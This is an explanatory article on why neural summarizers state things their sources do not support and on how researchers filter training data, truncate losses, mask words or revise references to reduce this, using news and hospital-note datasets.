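# Filtering training data or correcting finished summaries: two remedies for hallucination in neural summarizers, and what limits post-editors

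## How summarizers learn to state things their sources do not say

Automatic summarization turns a long text into a short one that keeps its main content. Older systems mostly copied whole sentences from the document. Most newer ones are abstractive, meaning that a neural network processes the document (the source) and generates new sentences one word at a time. New sentences can be shorter and more readable than copied ones, but they can also contain a name, a date or a claim that the source does not support. Researchers call such content hallucinated and call a summary without it faithful.

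Hallucinated content in a summary of a patient's information form could put the patient at risk, an example given in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Some researchers try to prevent hallucination by cleaning the examples from which a summarizer learns. Others leave the summarizer unchanged and use a second model to correct its summaries. Which approach makes sense depends a good deal on where the errors come from, and many come from the training examples.

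### What training rewards

To build a summarizer, developers collect pairs of a source and a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote for some other purpose. They then adjust the network until it gives the references a high probability. For a source x and a reference with the words y₁, y₂, … y_T, training minimizes

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]

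At each position, the model takes the source and the reference so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The lower the probability of the reference's actual next word, the larger the loss. The source only helps predict that word, and no term in the loss measures whether the source supports it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a text can therefore be inconsistent with its source and still have a reasonable likelihood.

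One of their articles is a BBC report on the politician Zac Goldsmith, whom Conservative voters had picked to run for mayor of London. The year of the election, 2016, appears in the reference but not in the article. Suppose, to simplify, that the reference reads "Conservative MP Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election", and that the pair is in the training set. After "contest the", a model that relied on the source alone might give "London" a probability of 0.90 and "2016" a probability of 0.02. The loss at that word is then −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training reduces the loss by making "2016" more likely, and at a probability of 0.60 the loss is only about 0.5. Because the source contains no evidence for the year, the model can only learn to put a year in front of an election and to take that year from somewhere else, so the year may be wrong on the next article.

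A fine-tuned GPT model in the same study got "2016" right for this article, but in the same sentence it gave the candidate's name as "Zac Goldwin" and described him as seeking the Labour nomination.

The logarithm in the training loss worsens the problem because improbable words add much more to the loss. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while a word with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, about 65 times as much. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) argue in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that this is why a few invalid references can change a model's behavior so much.

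*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) also gives direct evidence that summarizers pick up their additions from the reference summaries. The study trained two copies of the BART network to fill in a missing name or number in a summary, one on XSum, a BBC dataset, and the other on the news dataset CNN/DailyMail. It then tested both on correct details that an XSum summarizer had added without support in the source article. The XSum copy gave many of these details a high probability, while the other copy gave them a very low one. Both copies had the same pretraining, so much of the extra knowledge must have come from the XSum pairs.

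### Unsupported is not the same as false

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, whether or not that is true. The "2016" in the Goldsmith reference is correct but unfaithful, because the source does not support it. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is still faithful.

Unsupported details are sometimes true. Cao and his co-authors checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART had produced for XSum articles. About 68% had support in the source. Another 15.5% had no support but were true, such as "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" for a man who is only "Mr Juncker" in the article. And 14.8% had no support and were either false or impossible to confirm. Maynez and colleagues got much worse results from the best of their systems, which was older. Of its summaries, 73.1% contained hallucinated content, and only 7.8% of all its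 summaries were unfaithful but true. Part of the gap exists because they judged whole summaries rather than individual details, so one wrong name was enough to make a summary false, and all three annotators had to agree that a summary was factual before it counted. Both groups accept true additions that improve a summary, but the field has no consensus on this, and many researchers and companies want summaries to contain only what is in the source.

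Errors also differ in where their content comes from. An extrinsic error is content that appears nowhere in the source, like the first name in "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", which another system produced for the same article. An intrinsic error takes content from the source and combines or attributes it wrongly. For example, a third system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", but the article mentions Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, and the mayor it mentions is Boris Johnson. Ji and colleagues instead call an error intrinsic when it contradicts the source. In their example, a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, while the source gives 2019. They count this error as intrinsic, but under the first definition it is extrinsic if the source never mentions 2021.

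### XSum, CNN/DailyMail and MIMIC-III

Most of the evidence on the two remedies comes from three datasets, two of news and one of hospital notes. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) gives the lengths for the news sets, and *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) gives those for the hospital notes.

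| Dataset | Source | Reference | Average length of source and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC article without its introductory sentence | that introductory sentence | 430 and 23 words |
| CNN/DailyMail | news article | the story's highlights | 788 and 54 words |
| MIMIC-III | all notes from a hospital stay before discharge | the "Brief Hospital Course" section of the discharge summary | 7,553 and 370 tokens (words or pieces of words) |

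XSum has 226,711 pairs, each of which uses a news article's opening sentence as the reference summary of the rest. Journalists often give a full name, a title or a place only in that sentence, so the reference includes details that the remaining text doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read 500 test articles, each with its reference and the output of four summarizers. In 76.9% of the references, all three agreed on at least one hallucinated word. The figure for the four systems ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%.

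Extrinsic errors appeared in 73.1% of references and in 63% to 72% of system summaries, so the systems added outside material about as often as the journalists did. Intrinsic errors appeared in only 7.4% of references but in 17% to 20% of system summaries. Imitating the references could explain the extrinsic errors, but not all of the intrinsic ones. Some errors therefore come from the model itself, and a perfectly clean training set would probably not remove them.

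CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries stay much closer to their sources than XSum's do. Removing every pair whose reference names something absent from the source leaves 99% of CNN/DailyMail but 66% of XSum, according to counts that Adams and colleagues cite. Checking names also misses many of the problems in XSum, since it flags about a third of the references, while the annotators flagged three quarters. The problem extends beyond English. *mFACE* (2022) applied an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to training summaries in 45 languages. In all but three languages, the model classified fewer than half of the summaries as following from their sources.

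In MIMIC-III, a dataset of patient records from a Boston hospital, the reference summaries contain much that the source notes do not. Adams and colleagues found only 60% of the references' medical entities (diagnoses, drugs, procedures and so on) in the earlier notes, and their automatic test classified 59% of reference sentences as unsupported. According to one reference sentence, a coughing patient received Robitussin with codeine, but the matching notes mention the cough and neither drug.

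In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split whole discharge summaries from 200 admissions into 33,522 single facts and found that earlier notes supported 18.8% of them. Much of a discharge summary may consist of decisions the doctor makes at discharge, such as follow-up plans and medication changes, which no earlier note had recorded. A model trained to imitate such summaries learns to prescribe follow-up care without having seen the reasons for it.

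### How researchers measure support

Human annotation is slow, so most results rest on automatic scores.

Entity precision is the share of names, dates and numbers in a summary that also occur in the source. Entity recall is the share of the reference's names, dates and numbers that the summary also contains. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) introduced measures of this kind. The two belong together because a summary can reach perfect precision by naming almost nothing. The precision check works well for extrinsic errors. Cao's group found that, with intrinsic errors excluded, looking an entity up in the source correctly showed whether it was hallucinated about 93% of the time. The check misses intrinsic errors. For example, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" passes because London and Sadiq Khan are both in the article.

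Dependency-arc entailment can catch that case. A parser breaks the summary into grammatical links between pairs of words, and a trained model judges separately whether the source supports each link. The link between "mayor" and "Khan" should fail. Goyal and Durrett's *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) proposed the method, and their *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) described how the verdicts on the links combine into one for the sentence. The usual score is the percentage of links that pass.

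Question-answering scores assume that if a summary is consistent with its source, the same question should get similar answers from both (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020, *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*). One model writes questions from the summary, another answers them from the source, and the score reflects how well the answers match. An early version did poorly in the study by Maynez and colleagues, where its correlation with human judgments of faithfulness was 0.04, against 0.43 for an entailment model. One summary said that a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The generated question asked only what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer found in the source, "coal", matched the summary. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, rebuilt the method with better question writing and a check on whether the source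 can answer each question. Their version beat earlier ones by 14% on average on a standard benchmark.

ROUGE, the oldest of the common scores, compares a summary with the reference, not with the source. It counts the words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of words (ROUGE-2) the two share, or measures their longest common sequence of words (ROUGE-L). If the reference contains content the source does not support, a faithful summary loses points for leaving it out.

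The Goldsmith sentence shows how much ROUGE-1 penalizes a faithful summary. The simplified reference has 11 words. A faithful summary that drops only "2016" has 10, all of them in the reference, so its precision is 10/10, its recall 10/11 and its ROUGE-1 score 95.2. A summary that includes the unsupported "2016" scores 100, and one with the wrong year scores 90.9. On these numbers, adding a year raises the expected score whenever the chance of guessing it correctly is above about 48%.

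Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*, correct for this by deleting entities that the source lacks from each reference before computing ROUGE-1. Without "2016" in the reference, the faithful summary scores 100 and the one with the year scores 95.2, reversing their order. The order also reversed on real data. When they used a tool to cut unsupported entities from BART's XSum summaries, plain ROUGE-1 fell from 45.2 to 42.0, while the corrected score rose slightly, from 43.6 to 44.0. The correction covers only names, dates and numbers, so an unsupported phrase like "without complications" stays in the reference and still lowers the score of a summary that omits it.

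Hospital notes show the same bias. Dua and colleagues measured how far model summaries agreed with physicians on supported facts and, separately, on unsupported ones. ROUGE-L tracked agreement on the unsupported facts more closely, so a higher ROUGE score on such data is weak evidence of better summarizing.

### How often current models do it

The best recent figures come from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. In spring 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 summarize Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and European laws, 11,499 items in all. Four automatic checkers split each summary into single claims and looked for support in the source alone. Average scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the model and dataset, so the checkers found no support for roughly 20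 to 28 percent of the claims. The human-written reference summaries scored higher on every dataset except the research papers, where the writers had added background for lay readers. Human raters also found the references more faithful than the models' summaries.

Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, reports far lower numbers. Its leaderboard uses over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and a prompt that forbids outside knowledge. The company's detector gives each summary one score, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6% just after its release. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

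These two results are hard to reconcile. If a quarter of all claims lacked support, a summary with ten claims would almost always contain at least one unsupported claim, and Vectara's rates would be above 90%. The models and texts differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. More likely, the claim-by-claim checkers are strict and count any claim they fail to find in the source as unsupported, while a single score for a whole summary misses small errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, reports that both trained detectors and language models acting as judges still have trouble identifying hallucinations. The absolute rate is therefore uncertain, though it is clearly not zero. Liu and colleagues also asked their five models to write an abstract of the paper itself and found at least one error in every abstract. Claude named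 the wrong statistic for agreement between annotators and counted eight linguistic metrics where the paper has seven.

### Where the two remedies act

All of these 2026 models, like Llama-3.3-70B and Med42 in the discharge-summary study, worked from a prompt and were not trained on the references of the dataset in question. The argument about bad references applies directly to BART and the four summarizers that Maynez's annotators assessed, because their developers trained or fine-tuned them on thousands of source-reference pairs. Most of the research on the two remedies concerns this older type of model.

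Before a summarizer is fine-tuned, filtering removes training pairs, or parts of them, whose reference summary is not supported by the source. The summarizer then learns from what is left. Post-editing happens after the summarizer has produced a draft, when a separate model or procedure takes the source and the draft and returns a corrected summary. Someone who only prompts a commercial model has no training pairs to filter. A post-editor needs only the draft from the summarizer, so it can be used with either a fine-tuned or a prompted model.

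## The case for removing unfaithful training examples

XSum's test set includes a BBC article about plans for a cancer research centre in Manchester. The reference summary puts the government's contribution at £12.8m, but the article gives no figure. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows BART's six top candidate summaries of the article. All six said that the University of Manchester had received money for the centre, but each gave a different sum, between £1.2m and £5m.

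People who favor filtering think BART learned to add unsupported figures from reference summaries containing figures that their articles lack. Removing those references before training prevents the model from learning this behavior from them.

Filtering also doesn't slow the summarizer once it is in use, whereas a post-editor has to run on every draft. In the comparison in *CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021), post-editing doubled the time needed to produce a summary.

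### Filtering by names, by entailment and by score

Nan and colleagues built the simplest filter. It checks whether each name in a reference appears in the source and deletes any sentence containing a name that doesn't. If the reference has only that sentence, as in XSum, the filter deletes the whole pair. One matching word is enough, so "Barack Obama" passes if the source mentions only "Obama". The filter ignores dates and numbers because writers express them in too many ways. The Goldsmith reference would therefore survive despite its unsupported "2016". A reference that called him "Nigel Goldsmith" would also survive, because the surname matches.

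On XSum, BART's entity precision rose from 93.6% to 98.2% after filtering, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.6 to 45.4. But Nan's group measured both on a test set that had gone through the same filter, which removed a third of the articles. In the removed articles, the journalist's summary included a name missing from the text, and an unfiltered model could gain ROUGE points by guessing it. ROUGE would probably have fallen further on the full test set.

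An entailment filter checks the whole statement, not just the names. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) applies one to Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of a news article, as the source, with its headline, as the reference. Annotators judged 1,000 pairs and found that the first sentence supported the headline in 70.3% of them, while the full article did in 92.8%. So the full article supported most of the headlines that the first sentence didn't, but the model never saw it. Training on full articles would itself have been a remedy, but it requires more resources, and the group's second dataset, in Japanese, has only the first three sentences of each article.

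They trained a classifier on such judgments and deleted every training pair that it labeled unsupported. To make up for the lost data, they generated new headlines for the discarded articles and added the new pairs to the training data. In one example, the source sentence reported that suspected Muslim militants had killed five men from a village patrol. The ordinary model's headline placed the killings in Kashmir, which the sentence does not mention, while the new model's headline named no place.

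A human judge found 93 of 109 Gigaword headlines from the new model truthful, against 84 from the ordinary one. On the Japanese data the counts were 101 and 98, too close to mean much. ROUGE-1 held steady on Gigaword and fell from 48.1 to 45.6 on the Japanese data. The judge did not rate a model trained on the filtered pairs alone, so the only evidence that filtering by itself made headlines more truthful comes from automatic scores, mainly those of the classifier used to filter the pairs.

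Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022), in *X-FACTOR*, used an adjustable score in place of a yes-or-no label. For a training set D, their rule is

D_clean = {(x, y) in D : s(x, y) > t}

Here s(x, y) is a model's score for how well source x supports reference y, and t is a threshold. They tried three scoring models: an entailment model trained on the ANLI dataset, the consistency classifier FactCC, and SummaC, which applies entailment sentence by sentence. They then fine-tuned Google's Pegasus summarizer on the examples that passed.

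### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Loss truncation uses the summarizer's own training loss to identify unfaithful examples, so it needs no separate detector. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts absent from the source. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Of the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained facts absent from the source.

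Training starts as usual, on all the data. Early losses say little about which references are bad, and even a bad reference can teach the model fluent phrasing. After this warm start, the program keeps a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples and finds the cutoff that separates the highest share c from the rest. From then on, each example contributes

loss used = loss × 1[loss < cutoff]

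where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. An example above the cutoff has no effect on the model.

The mathematical case for this rests on two ways of measuring how far the model's distribution p̂ is from the distribution p of the references. Ordinary training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖p̂), which becomes infinite if the model gives even one possible reference a probability of zero. Total variation (TV) measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's summaries from the references, on a scale from 0 to 1. A few bad references can barely move it, but it is hard to train on directly. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

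TV(p, p̂)² ≤ ½ KL(p_c‖p̂) + 2c + c²

where p_c is the distribution left after removing any share c of the references. Suppose that a model matches 90% of the references perfectly and gives the other 10% a probability of zero. Its TV is 0.1 and its KL divergence is infinite. With c = 0.1, the first term on the right is zero, so the bound says that TV is at most √0.21, or about 0.46. That is loose, but it shows that a model can ignore some references and still stay within a known distance of the whole set.

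In their Gigaword experiment, c was 0.6. If only 35% of headlines needed outside facts, then at least two fifths of what the program ignored was sound. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The new model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with standard decoding and 3.63 for the human headlines. The new model's score also depended on a second step, in which it generated many headlines for each article and the program picked one from the tenth with the lowest loss. That step adds work every time the model is used, and the study includes no human factuality score for loss truncation without it.

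Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, checked whether unfaithful references have higher losses. On XSum, after one pass through the data, the average loss was 0.049 for references with an unsupported name, date or number and 0.043 for the rest. The two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. Loss truncation reduced the share of XSum summaries with an unsupported name, date or number only from 76.9% to 72.6%. On CNN/DailyMail, the share fell further, from 68.1% to 58.8%.

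Most words in a reference are not names or numbers, so their losses hide the signal. Flores and Cohan's fine-grained version therefore decides what to drop from the entity words alone:

score = −Σ 1[yₜ belongs to an entity] · log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

loss used = loss × 1[score < cutoff]

On Cochrane medical reviews, this cut the share of summaries with unsupported entities from 42.7% under ordinary truncation to 20.6%, but ROUGE-L also fell, from 37.6 to 21.8. On XSum and CNN/DailyMail, it did slightly worse than ordinary truncation. Flores and Cohan attribute this to noisier data, but their measurements suggest a more direct cause for XSum. Unsupported entities in that dataset had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), so the cutoff would tend to remove the wrong references. Their starting model had already been fine-tuned on all of XSum, which may have made its unsupported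 names easy to predict.

### Masking single words

In the simplified Goldsmith reference, ten of the eleven words are fine. Goyal and Durrett's method in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* keeps those ten and ignores the eleventh. Their dependency-arc detector marks each word of a reference as supported or not, and training minimizes

loss = −Σ Mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

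where Mₜ is 1 for a supported word and 0 for an unsupported one. At "2016" the mask is 0, so the large loss at that word disappears, and nothing pushes the model to make a year more likely.

They trained three versions of BART on 50,000 XSum pairs and had seven annotators judge each version's summaries of 50 articles. On average, annotators judged summaries factual 46.5% of the time with masking, 39.1% with loss truncation and 37.4% with ordinary training. The share of summaries in which the detector found an error fell from 74.0% to 61.4%. Masking improved factuality in this small test, but most summaries still contained an error.

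Masking does not teach the model what to write in place of the unsupported word. To address this, a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues added a "reject" option to the vocabulary. During training, the model can reduce its loss on an unpredictable name or number by putting probability on "reject", and a penalty stops it from doing so everywhere. When the model writes a summary, a high probability of "reject" lowers the score of a candidate sentence. For the Manchester article, the new model's summary mentioned the research centre and left out the money. Even without this second penalty, the share of summaries that the dependency-arc detector accepted rose from 34.6% to 39.1%, with ROUGE-1 unchanged at 45.1.

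### How much data survives

The filters disagree widely about how much of the same dataset is usable.

| Filter | Dataset | Pairs before | Pairs after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues: names | CNN/DailyMail | 287,112 | 286,791 | 99.9% |
| Nan and colleagues: names | XSum | 203,540 | 135,155 | 66% |
| Flores and Cohan: names, dates and numbers, whole pair dropped | CNN/DailyMail | 287,113 | 187,465 | 65% |
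| Flores and Cohan: names, dates and numbers, whole pair dropped | XSum | 204,045 | 110,745 | 54% |
| Choubey and colleagues: every word of every name | XSum | 204,017 | 50,270 | 24.6% |
| Chaudhury and colleagues: ANLI score above 0.90 | XSum | about 204,000 | 6,925 | 3.4% |
| Chaudhury and colleagues: ANLI score above 0.98 | XSum | about 204,000 | 5,906 | 2.9% |
| Matsumaru and colleagues: entailment | Gigaword | 3.8 million | 2,695,325 | 71% |
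| Matsumaru and colleagues: entailment | Japanese news | 1.7 million | 841,640 | 49% |

The filter keeps 99.9% of CNN/DailyMail partly because it deletes sentences rather than whole pairs. A typical reference has about four sentences, so it can lose one and stay in the dataset. When Flores and Cohan deleted whole pairs and also counted dates and numbers, only 65% was left. The choice matters even more for their Cochrane data, where many references include a sentence saying the evidence is current to a date that doesn't appear in the source. Deleting those sentences left 3,479 of 3,568 pairs, and deleting the pairs left 245.

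Every XSum reference is a single sentence, so the differences come from the tests. Counting dates and numbers lowers the share of references that pass from 66% to 54%. Choubey's group required every word of every name to be in the source, so a reference with a full name fails if the article uses only the surname. This is common in XSum, so the rule probably removes many pairs that most readers would accept. The ANLI filter tests the entire statement and requires near certainty. Entailment models like this one also have trouble judging a long article all at once, which may lower scores even for good references.

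Maynez and colleagues found hallucinated words in 76.9% of XSum references, so if the training set resembles the test set, a perfect filter would keep at most about 23% of the pairs. By that estimate, about two thirds of the pairs that Nan's filter keeps are still unfaithful in some way, while the ANLI filter, which keeps 3% of the pairs, discards at least 85% of the faithful ones. Choubey's subset, at 24.6%, is about the right size, but nobody has shown that it contains the right pairs.

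### What the smaller dataset costs

Choubey and colleagues trained BART once on all of XSum and once on the quarter that passed their filter.

| Training data | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 204,017 pairs | 45.70 | 22.53 | 37.54 | 53.69 |
| Filtered, 50,270 pairs | 41.66 | 18.39 | 33.66 | 42.58 |

They argue that the discarded pairs also contained useful knowledge of the task. Filtering should cause some of the drop, because a model that has stopped guessing unsupported names matches fewer of the unsupported names in the references. The table does not show how much of the drop this explains. In Nan's experiment, where the filter was milder and the test references contained only supported names, recall barely changed, from 80.3% to 79.6%. A moderate filter can therefore remove unsupported names without losing many supported ones, but this may not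 hold for a strict filter.

The amount of data may also not be to blame. Choubey's comparison lacks a model trained on a random quarter of XSum, which would have settled the matter. In one of Chaudhury's experiments, Pegasus lost almost no ROUGE-L with only 6,925 pairs. In Choubey's case, the selection itself may have done harm. A reference with five names has more chances to fail the filter than a reference with one, so the remaining references probably contain fewer names, and a model trained on them would learn to include fewer. Much of the loss is avoidable in any case. When Choubey's group trained first on all pairs and then on the clean ones, a step in their CaPE method, ROUGE-1 fell by less than one point.

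Chaudhury and colleagues varied the threshold of two filters on XSum. In the table below, FactCC and FactGraph are automatic scores for faithfulness.

| Filter and threshold | ROUGE-L | FactCC | FactGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 38.0 | 32.6 | 19.3 |
| ANLI, 0.90 | 37.9 | 34.5 | 16.2 |
| ANLI, 0.95 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 18.6 |
| ANLI, 0.98 | 37.1 | 34.9 | 17.9 |
| FactCC, 0.90 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 17.6 |
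| FactCC, 0.95 | 35.5 | 47.9 | 23.5 |
| FactCC, 0.98 | 35.1 | 44.5 | 24.0 |

Every filtered model has a lower ROUGE-L score and a higher FactCC score than the unfiltered one, so overlap and faithfulness move in opposite directions. The pattern is uneven, though. Raising the FactCC threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 improved all three scores, while the ANLI filter worsened the FactGraph score at every threshold, so a stricter threshold does not reliably make summaries more faithful.

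Loss truncation shows a steadier trade-off between faithfulness and ROUGE. In the 2023 study by Cao and colleagues, dropping 30%, 50% and 70% of XSum examples raised the share of summaries that the dependency-arc detector accepted from 34.6% to 36.4%, 37.5% and 38.8%. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 44.1, 43.7 and 42.7. The summaries also contained slightly fewer words from outside the source, so some of the gain may have come from more copying.

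Lower overlap can mean that a summary has lost an invented detail or that it has lost real content. Both happened with one article about South Sudan. When Pegasus was trained on unfiltered data, its summary included a UN warning that the civil war could be the world's worst since World War Two, a warning that is not in the article. When it was trained on data filtered with ANLI, its summary described the war only as "spiralling out of control". This is faithful but leaves out the article's main news, that UN officials were now speaking of possible genocide. The summary from the model trained on data selected with SummaC included that news.

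### When the detector is wrong

A filter can only remove what its detector finds, and detectors make many mistakes. Matsumaru's English classifier was right on 91.7% of held-out pairs and the Japanese one on 83.9%. The detector version that Goyal and Durrett used for masking found 84% of all unsupported words, and 62% of the words it flagged were unsupported. Those last two figures are somewhat too high, because Goyal and Durrett picked that version by its results on the test data.

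This objection has little force for fairly clean data but a good deal for XSum. Suppose a classifier is right 92% of the time on both good and bad pairs. On Gigaword, where about 70% of pairs are good, 96% of the pairs it kept would be good. On XSum, where at most 23% are good, it would keep about 27% of the pairs, and more than a fifth of those would still be unfaithful.

Better detectors seem to make better filters. Chaudhury's group compared their scoring models with human labels by measuring the chance that a faithful summary outscores an unfaithful one. This was 0.81 for ANLI, 0.84 for FactCC and 0.92 for SummaC. The summarizers trained on each model's selections ranked in the same order on FactGraph, with scores of 18.6, 24.0 and 30.6. Three cases are weak evidence, however, and the summarizer trained on SummaC's selections also had by far the lowest ROUGE-L, 31.2.

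Mistakes are also more likely on some kinds of examples. A reference that requires arithmetic on its source may have a high loss simply because it is hard, and Cao's group concede that their method might reject such examples. *FaithLens* (2025), which describes a newer hallucination detector, reports a related problem in the detector's own training data. Filtering for correct labels could leave too many easy cases, so its developers added a step to keep the data diverse. Such mistakes do the least harm with masking, because a false alarm removes only one word from training rather than a whole pair.

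### True details that the source lacks

Filtering also removes true background knowledge. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, found that 59.9% of the places named in XSum references are absent from the source. They then searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for the things each source mentions and followed every link one step, which turned up 31.6% of the missing places.

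One of Dong and colleagues' articles reports a fire at a company called Plasgran in Wimblington. The reference summary mentions a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, but neither "plastics" nor the county appears in the article. Wikidata lists Wimblington as part of Cambridgeshire and Plasgran as a plastics recycler. Most readers would find the reference more helpful than the article's wording, but an entity filter would delete it. Dong and colleagues conclude that researchers should give summarizers access to such facts and stop restricting them to names in the source.

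The same article also illustrates the case for filtering, because the summarizer guessed that the fire was in Oxfordshire. In the 2021 study by Cao and colleagues, about half of the unsupported details BART added on XSum were true, so a filter that stopped all of them would lose roughly one true detail for every false or unverifiable one. That seems worthwhile for most uses, since a reader who has only the summary cannot tell which details are true.

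Wikidata also leaves about two thirds of the missing places unexplained, and following links for three steps explained few more. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since a typical article is one step away from 790 facts about places. But Wikidata is incomplete, so the true share of background knowledge could be higher. None of this is an objection to filtering for anyone who wants summaries to contain only what the source supports.

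### Newer models and training against errors

These results may not carry over to newer models. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that language models of up to 7 billion parameters still hallucinate after ordinary fine-tuning and that earlier remedies give mixed results on these models. Several recent methods keep unfaithful summaries and use them as examples of what to avoid.

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had various language models summarize the training documents and used GPT-4o to mark hallucinated passages in the summaries. They then fine-tuned models on the clean summaries and on the marked passages. Unlikelihood training was the most effective of the three techniques they tried. It lowers the probability of the marked words, whereas masking would only have left them out of the training loss.

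*TrueBrief* (2026) describes a way to deliberately create unfaithful summaries for training small models. A program replaces some of the names in a good summary with related but false ones, or a language model paraphrases the text and adds unsupported claims. The summarizer is then trained on pairs of good and bad versions to prefer the good one. These methods still need either a reliable way to tell faithful text from unfaithful, or a supply of summaries known to be good.

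## The case for repairing flawed examples instead of discarding them

Filtering hospital records can leave very little training data. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams and colleagues began with about 45,000 pairs from MIMIC-III. They dropped every reference in which more than a tenth of the medical entities or more than a quarter of the words had no match in the notes, which left about 6,000 pairs. Requiring support for every entity would have left fewer than 2,000.

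Many of the discarded references were only partly wrong. A summary that mentions an undocumented cough medicine still shows a model how doctors write, which events of a hospital stay they include, and in what order. Filtering removes this useful material along with the errors, which may partly explain why ROUGE and entity recall fell so far when Choubey's group trained BART on a quarter of XSum. Several researchers have therefore kept the flawed examples and rewritten them, labeled them by quality, or used them to show the model what to avoid.

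### How a model learns to rewrite references

Adams's group had 595,300 unsupported reference sentences, far too many to rewrite by hand, so they trained a model (the reviser) to do it. Since no collection of bad reference sentences paired with corrected versions existed for training, the group made one by corrupting good sentences.

First, a program matches each reference sentence to up to five sentences from the notes. An average stay has 703 sentences of notes and a reference of about 24 sentences. The program picks the matches with BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, so it can match an abbreviation to the full term. After each pick, words that already have a good match count for less, so the next pick tends to cover the words that still lack one.

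A reference sentence counts as supported if the notes contain all its medical entities and its BERTScore match is at least 0.75. Fifty-nine percent of the sentences failed this test. BERTScore alone would have missed some of them. One says that a chest tube "was removed without complications", which closely matches a note that describes the removal but does not mention complications. Checking entities alone would also have missed some, such as a sentence about social workers visiting a patient after a stillbirth. The notes record the stillbirth but do not mention social workers.

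The group then added errors to the 417,318 supported sentences. They first trained a BART model to restore sentences in which a program had deleted a stretch of words and swapped some entities for related ones from similar records. To make the model introduce errors, they withheld the original entities, so it filled the gaps with plausible wrong ones. They also instructed it to reverse one more swap than the program had made, which led it to change a correct entity. In the resulting sentences, 38% of the entities had no support, close to the 40% in the real references.

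The reviser receives a spoiled sentence with the matching notes and learns to produce the original. In some training examples, the input is an unrelated sentence from the same reference, which teaches the reviser to ignore a hopeless sentence and summarize the notes. Training also includes bad revisions, such as a second spoiled version of the sentence, and lowers their probability:

loss = −Σ log p(good revision | sentence, notes) − Σ log(1 − p(bad revision | sentence, notes))

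A bad revision with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1.

Some references need a small cut and others a complete rewrite, so two codes at the start of the input control how much the reviser changes. One sets the share of words to keep from the old sentence, and the other sets the share to take from the notes. For each unsupported sentence, the group varied the share taken from the notes to get ten candidates, then replaced the sentence with the candidate that had the best BERTScore match. In a "more abstractive" version, they also penalized candidates for copying long passages. The group then trained a new summarizer on all 45,000 pairs.

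In one of their examples, the reference sentence is about a coughing patient who received Robitussin with codeine. The reviser removed both drugs and wrote that on arrival "she was on BiPAP and had a cough" (BiPAP is breathing support through a mask). The group presents this revision as supported, but it seems to be wrong. According to the notes, the emergency ward had taken her off BiPAP before the transfer, and on arrival she told the staff that she no longer needed it. The reviser replaced an extrinsic error with an intrinsic one, which an entity check cannot catch.

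### What revision did for hospital summaries

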